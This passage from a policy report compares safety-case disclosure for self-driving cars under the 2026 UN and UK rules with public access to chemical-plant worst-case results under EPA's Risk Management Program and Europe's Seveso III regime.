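Some newer designs also give developers fewer places to measure. In an end-to-end system, one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. According to a Japanese paper in the same collection, limited visibility into these decisions makes it hard to find the cause of an accident. A developer that can't separate perception from decision-making may have to rely on measures of the car's behaviour, such as how closely it passes pedestrians. These can show that something is wrong, but not which assumption failed.

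### The UN regulation in late 2026

The United Nations has written two closely related sets of rules on automated driving, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, reports that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first, a global technical regulation, on 24 June 2026. It does not bind manufacturers directly. Countries are expected to begin bringing all or part of it into their own rules, and must give notice if they decide they can't, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

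The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it was still a draft in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027. Officials hope to adopt the accompanying guidance in March, so manufacturers and authorities may have to work without it for about two months.

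Manufacturers must submit a safety case that uses claims, arguments and evidence to show that the driving system meets the requirements and is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor the vehicles' performance on the road (UN News, 2026). A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these three duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Much therefore depends on the quality of the argument and of the official who reads it.

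The driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supports the global regulation but objects that nobody can yet measure this standard. The objection has merit, because a company could make its car look safer by assuming a less careful human driver. A proposal for the guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, so that the authority could see the assumption and dispute it.

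The alliance also complains that safety-case duties regulate a company's internal processes, while American standards traditionally regulate the vehicle's performance, and it warns of risks to confidential business information. But tests cover only a small share of the conditions a car will meet on the road, and under the American system manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Good paperwork doesn't guarantee a safe car, but without a duty to submit the safety argument, an official may have no way to learn what the company assumed about the conditions that tests don't cover. NHTSA is considering a chapter on safety cases in its updated guidance, but the guidance is voluntary, and comments are open until July 2027.

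One company can sell a self-driving system to another as a part. The British government and its vehicle approval agency have considered letting authorities approve such a system separately from the car. One benefit they see is that an authority would not have to repeat the assessment for each type of vehicle. They also warn that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. The developer may know how the system reacts when a sensor is blocked, but only the carmaker knows where the sensors will go and how dirty they will get.

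### Lying to the minister

British law adds a criminal penalty of up to five years in prison. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle, or applying to be, commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading safety information, or fails to supply safety information that regulations or an official notice require. Section 24 did not come into force when the Act passed in May 2024, and the government has said it aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

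Information counts as relevant to safety if it "would affect a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. This test is close to the definition of a key assumption, and it doesn't depend on what the company thinks. American nuclear operators, by contrast, have to report a doubt under their general duty only once they have identified it as significant. A British developer that found 20 double misses could not excuse an incomplete answer by saying that its engineers were still discussing what the number meant.

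The duty still has a gap, because a company commits no offence merely by omitting the number of double misses if no regulation or notice requires it. The omission could become an offence if the company also tells the minister that its sensors fail independently, since that statement would then be misleading. Much will depend on how precisely the regulations describe what an applicant must submit.

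A company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. That defence is not available to anyone, including an individual engineer, who destroys or alters required information to stop accurate information from reaching the minister. The Act contains an aggravated offence for cases where the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and someone then dies or is seriously injured. It also covers the liability of senior managers.

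An American case shows the sort of omission these offences could cover. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a San Francisco robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The dragging was also the most useful detail for judging the safety case, because it showed that pulling over after a crash is not always safe.

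### What an operator publishes

Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities. Its 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explains how the company combines arguments about its hardware, the car's driving behaviour and its operations to judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The paper does not contain the full evidence for any particular release. Waymo also publishes crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers. The public can therefore see the method and many of the results, but few of the assumptions that connect them.

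The regulator saw more when Waymo applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit to run driverless cars commercially. Waymo had to explain how the cars would handle certain conditions, when they would need help from a person and how the company would respond to collisions. After someone requested the application under the state's public records law, Waymo sued in January 2022 to keep parts of it confidential as trade secrets, and a court granted an injunction the next month.

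Some of that material probably deserved protection, since a rival could learn from how Waymo solves hard driving problems. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing the general conditions in which a car needs human help. A city that knew those conditions could ask what would happen if a power cut or a large fire put hundreds of cars in them at once, and whether enough people would be available to help.

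NHTSA also publishes crash reports from operators of automated vehicles. Since it began collecting them in 2021, it has let companies claim as confidential whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions its developer designed it for. A crash inside those conditions is evidence against the safety case, while one outside them suggests that the car was in conditions the case did not cover. When a company withholds this information, readers can't tell which assumption to doubt.

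## Chemical sites: public assumptions, restricted results

Anyone can read online most of an American chemical plant's assumptions about a possible gas leak, but they normally have to visit a reading room to see the plant's estimate of how far the gas would travel. Waymo does roughly the reverse, publishing its crash rates but few of the assumptions behind its safety case.

The plants report under the Risk Management Program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress called for the programme in 1990, six years after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. A site that holds more than a set amount of a listed substance must send EPA a plan that explains how the site prevents accidents, how it would respond to one, and how a very bad accident could affect the neighbours.

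### A worst case set by regulation

For toxic gases, the regulation fixes most of the calculation. In the text reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, the site assumes that the greatest amount it holds in any one vessel escapes as gas within ten minutes. EPA's *Atmospheric conditions used for off-site consequence analyses* adds a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and very stable air, as on a calm, clear night. Gas thins out slowly in such air, so it stays dangerous for longer. Ohio Administrative Code's *Rule 3745-104-09*, a state version of the regulation, allows other values if local weather records justify them. The regulation also sets the concentration at which each gas stops being a serious threat.

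Gases kept liquid by refrigeration can be an exception. EPA lets a site treat a spill of such a gas as a liquid if a wall around the tank would hold the spill in a pool more than a centimetre deep.

Suppose an invented site stores six containers of chlorine, each holding 2,000 pounds. It counts only one of them:

2,000 pounds / 10 minutes = 200 pounds per minute

The site then finds the distance in EPA's (2013) look-up tables or calculates it with a model. If the distance is 3 miles, a circle with that radius covers about 28 square miles. If 1,000 people live in each square mile, the site reports that 28,000 people could be affected.

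A reader who knows the method will understand that one leak would not harm all 28,000 people, because the gas would drift downwind and might cover only a tenth of the circle, with 2,800 people in it. The figure also doesn't indicate how likely a leak is. It could be too low, because a fire might burst all six containers and the regulation requires the calculation to include only one.

The site still supplies some assumptions. If company rules forbid filling a tank more than halfway, the site may calculate from half a tank. That halves the calculated release rate and shortens the distance, but the results are accurate only if staff obey the rule.

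A prescribed method can also miss a serious danger. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people, 12 of them first responders, according to The Texas Lawbook's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026). The company had filed a plan, but it covered ammonia because ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list. Publishing every result in that plan would not have warned anyone of the risk of this explosion.

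### What is online

*40 C.F.R. § 68.165* requires each site to file its assumptions and results together. EPA may put only some of them in its online database, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lists which ones.

| Item in the worst case for a toxic gas | Who supplies it | Online? |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed and stability of the air | The regulation | Yes |
| Duration of the release | The regulation | Yes |
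| Calculation method | The site | Yes |
| Type of terrain | The site | Yes |
| Safeguards that need no power or staff, such as a wall | The site | Yes |
| Name of the gas in the scenario | The site | No |
| Amount released, and how fast | The site | No |
| Distance the gas would travel | The site | No |
| People, schools and parks within that distance | The site | No |

The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the rule that made this distinction, explains that the agencies could post some items online because they were fixed values already widely known. Sites must also describe a more likely accident. They choose the duration of that release themselves, and the agencies kept the duration offline.

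The amount released has to stay offline along with the distance, because anyone who knew the amount could use the public method to work out the distance. The half-full tank is a key assumption, but it affects only the figures that EPA withholds, so online readers can't see its effect. Some commenters on the rule thought the online items would be meaningless without the rest. They were right about the wind speed, which is nearly always the same, but it is useful to know whether a site counted on a wall to contain a spill.

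### The law of 1999

EPA had planned to put everything online and had designed an electronic form to collect it. The FBI and the intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. EPA agreed to leave out the four sections on consequences. But under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone could still have requested those sections in electronic form and posted them online.

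The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) closed that route by exempting the sections from such requests. It also gave the President a year to weigh the risk of terrorism against the safety benefits of disclosure and write rules on access. The rules had to let any member of the public read paper copies for a limited number of sites. An official who wilfully discloses more than the rules allow can be fined up to a total of $1 million a year, but not imprisoned.

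The law restricts officials, and researchers who receive the data, but not the companies. A site can publish its own results if it tells EPA, and about 1,000 of more than 15,000 sites had done so by August 2000.

### Inside a reading room

The 2000 rule provides for at least 50 reading rooms across the country. A visitor who shows government photo identification and signs a sheet may read the results for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the United States. This limit does not apply to sites in the district where the visitor lives or works, or to sites elsewhere whose danger zone reaches into that district. To book a visit, people must give their name, telephone number and address, and the sites they want to read about, according to omb.report, a website that collects federal paperwork.

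Visitors may take notes by hand but may not photocopy or remove the pages. Some commenters wanted to ban notes too, because people could post them online. The agencies replied that copying by hand takes time and that handwritten notes would seem less reliable than official documents. At ten sites a month, one person would need 125 years to cover 15,000 sites. The limits make it hard to compile a national list but do little to stop someone from learning about a single plant.

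Residents can also learn the results from local officials, who may let them read paper copies without checking identification and may describe the results in their own words. The rule also requires EPA to tell anyone who asks whether an address might lie in a danger zone, though not which plant is responsible.

### The arguments over disclosure

The Department of Justice (2000) made the security case, finding that an attacker choosing a target would want to know the distance, the number of people and the kinds of buildings within reach. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted in *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) that activists would put the information online. Logomasini was still complaining in *Freedom of Information or Right to Terrorize* (2010) that nearly anyone could get it.

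Some in the chemical industry also warned about terrorists, according to MapCruzin's *RTK or Left-To-Wonder*, a right-to-know campaign page. Other opponents said that disclosing such unlikely accidents would frighten people and lower the value of their homes.

The campaigners answered that keeping results offline did nothing to make the plants safer. MapCruzin also pointed out that the names and addresses of the sites, their chemicals and EPA's own calculation program would be online anyway. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) says motivated and skilled people could estimate the results "with relative ease", while the joint rule says this would take "significant effort and know-how". If EPA's assessment is right, the restriction mostly affects ordinary residents, who are less likely to do the calculation. The restriction is easier to defend as a way to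 prevent a searchable ranking of every plant in the country than as a way to keep one plant's results secret.

Commenters complained that the agencies had not put numbers on the risks and benefits. The agencies said they lacked the data, which was true, but a rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Sites in the programme reported 33 deaths from accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999, or about 6.6 a year. Suppose that posting the results would have prevented a tenth of these deaths, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Posting would then save lives overall only if it raised the yearly chance of an attack by less than

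0.66 / 1,000 = 0.00066

or about 1 in 1,500. Nobody could estimate the effect on terrorism that precisely. The agencies expected an attack to do far more harm than an accident, which favours secrecy. But Bhopal shows that a leak can kill thousands, and five years without such a disaster say little about how often one might happen. Even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

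### Whether disclosure cut accidents or helped attackers

EPA expected disclosure to reduce accidents significantly but admitted it could not say by how much. Its main evidence came from another programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, which publishes the toxic emissions of individual plants. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%, and plants that the press had criticised cut theirs more than others. EPA acknowledged that other causes had contributed. The larger cuts at criticised plants may also be partly due to chance, since a newspaper is most likely to name a plant after an unusually bad year, and emissions would often fall the next year anyway. Emissions are also easier to manage than accidents, because a company can see them fall from one year to the next.

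EPA's evidence on how people use information is more convincing, and it suggests that few would visit a reading room. Local committees held paper records on about 560,000 sites with hazardous chemicals and received about 3,500 requests a year, roughly one per committee. People were at least 250 times more likely to look at environmental data on a popular website than to request these records. EPA also found that the penalties in the 1999 law were making officials reluctant to obtain or discuss the results, even where the law allowed it.

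There is just as little evidence about attacks. By August 2000, law enforcement had stopped two recent plots to cause chemical releases in the United States, and no such plot had succeeded. The full results were never online, so this record can't show what would have happened if they had been. Researchers could compare accidents at the 1,000 sites that published their results with accidents elsewhere, but companies with good safety records may have been more willing to publish.

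More recent figures don't settle the question either. The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* reports that industrial accidents that released chemicals rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. Access to the results had already been limited for two decades by then, so the limits can't easily explain the rise.

### The rule in 2026

Every administration since Barack Obama's has amended the prevention programme. In 2024 EPA gave communities near a site more access to information about it. EPA's proposed *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, would change those provisions. A law firm's alert by Emerson, Rice and colleagues (2026) describes the change as a limit on public information. The proposal would also remove the requirement for an outside audit after a serious accident, so fewer outsiders would see a site's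 files when its assumptions were in doubt.

According to the government's regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, the proposal would preserve long-term public access "while balancing site security concerns". Chernila and Pacenza (2026) accuse EPA of ignoring the suppression of information in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*. EPA had apparently not issued a final rule by early December, so the 2024 rule still applied, although many of its main duties do not begin until 2027. The reading rooms have their legal basis in the 1999 law and the separate rule of 2000, which the proposal would not amend.

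### Europe: open on request

The European Union lets officials decide separately for each site what to disclose. Under its Seveso III Directive of 2012, operators of the most hazardous sites must send a safety report to a public authority, and anyone may ask the authority for a copy. Britain kept its own version, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, after leaving the EU. The authority in Britain is usually the Health and Safety Executive, acting jointly with an environmental regulator.

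An operator can ask the authority to withhold parts of the report, for example to protect public security or a trade secret, and the authority can also do so on its own initiative. The operator then prepares an amended version, which can be a non-technical summary, for the authority to approve. So the operator does not have the final say, unlike a Californian AI developer, which redacts its own documents. American nuclear regulators similarly rule on requests to keep filings confidential.

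The amended version must at least describe the hazards in general terms and the possible effects on people and the environment, but it need not include the assumptions. The directive doesn't specify what wind speed or leak duration to assume, so the operator largely chooses and justifies these. A resident who receives only this version may learn that a toxic cloud could reach the local school, but not whether the operator assumed a leak of one minute or one hour. At least every five years, the operator must send basic safety advice to people who live close enough to be affected, even if they haven't requested it.

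An authority that refuses a request must give its reasons in writing. It may refuse only on the grounds listed in EU law on environmental information, which it must interpret narrowly, and it must weigh the public interest in disclosure each time. The requester can seek a reconsideration and then go to a court or another independent body. British law follows the same pattern. After an internal review, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can read the withheld text, and then appeal to a tribunal. (Scotland has its own commissioner.) However, a minister can limit this review by certifying that disclosure would harm national security, and the commissioner must treat the certificate as conclusive.

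Americans have no similar way to argue that the results for a particular plant should be online, because Congress exempted the whole category from freedom of information requests. The European procedure allows this argument, but it is slow, and the person appealing has to argue for the release of pages they have not read. The commissioner can read those pages, which partly makes up for that disadvantage, especially if the missing text turns out to be an ordinary assumption about the weather.
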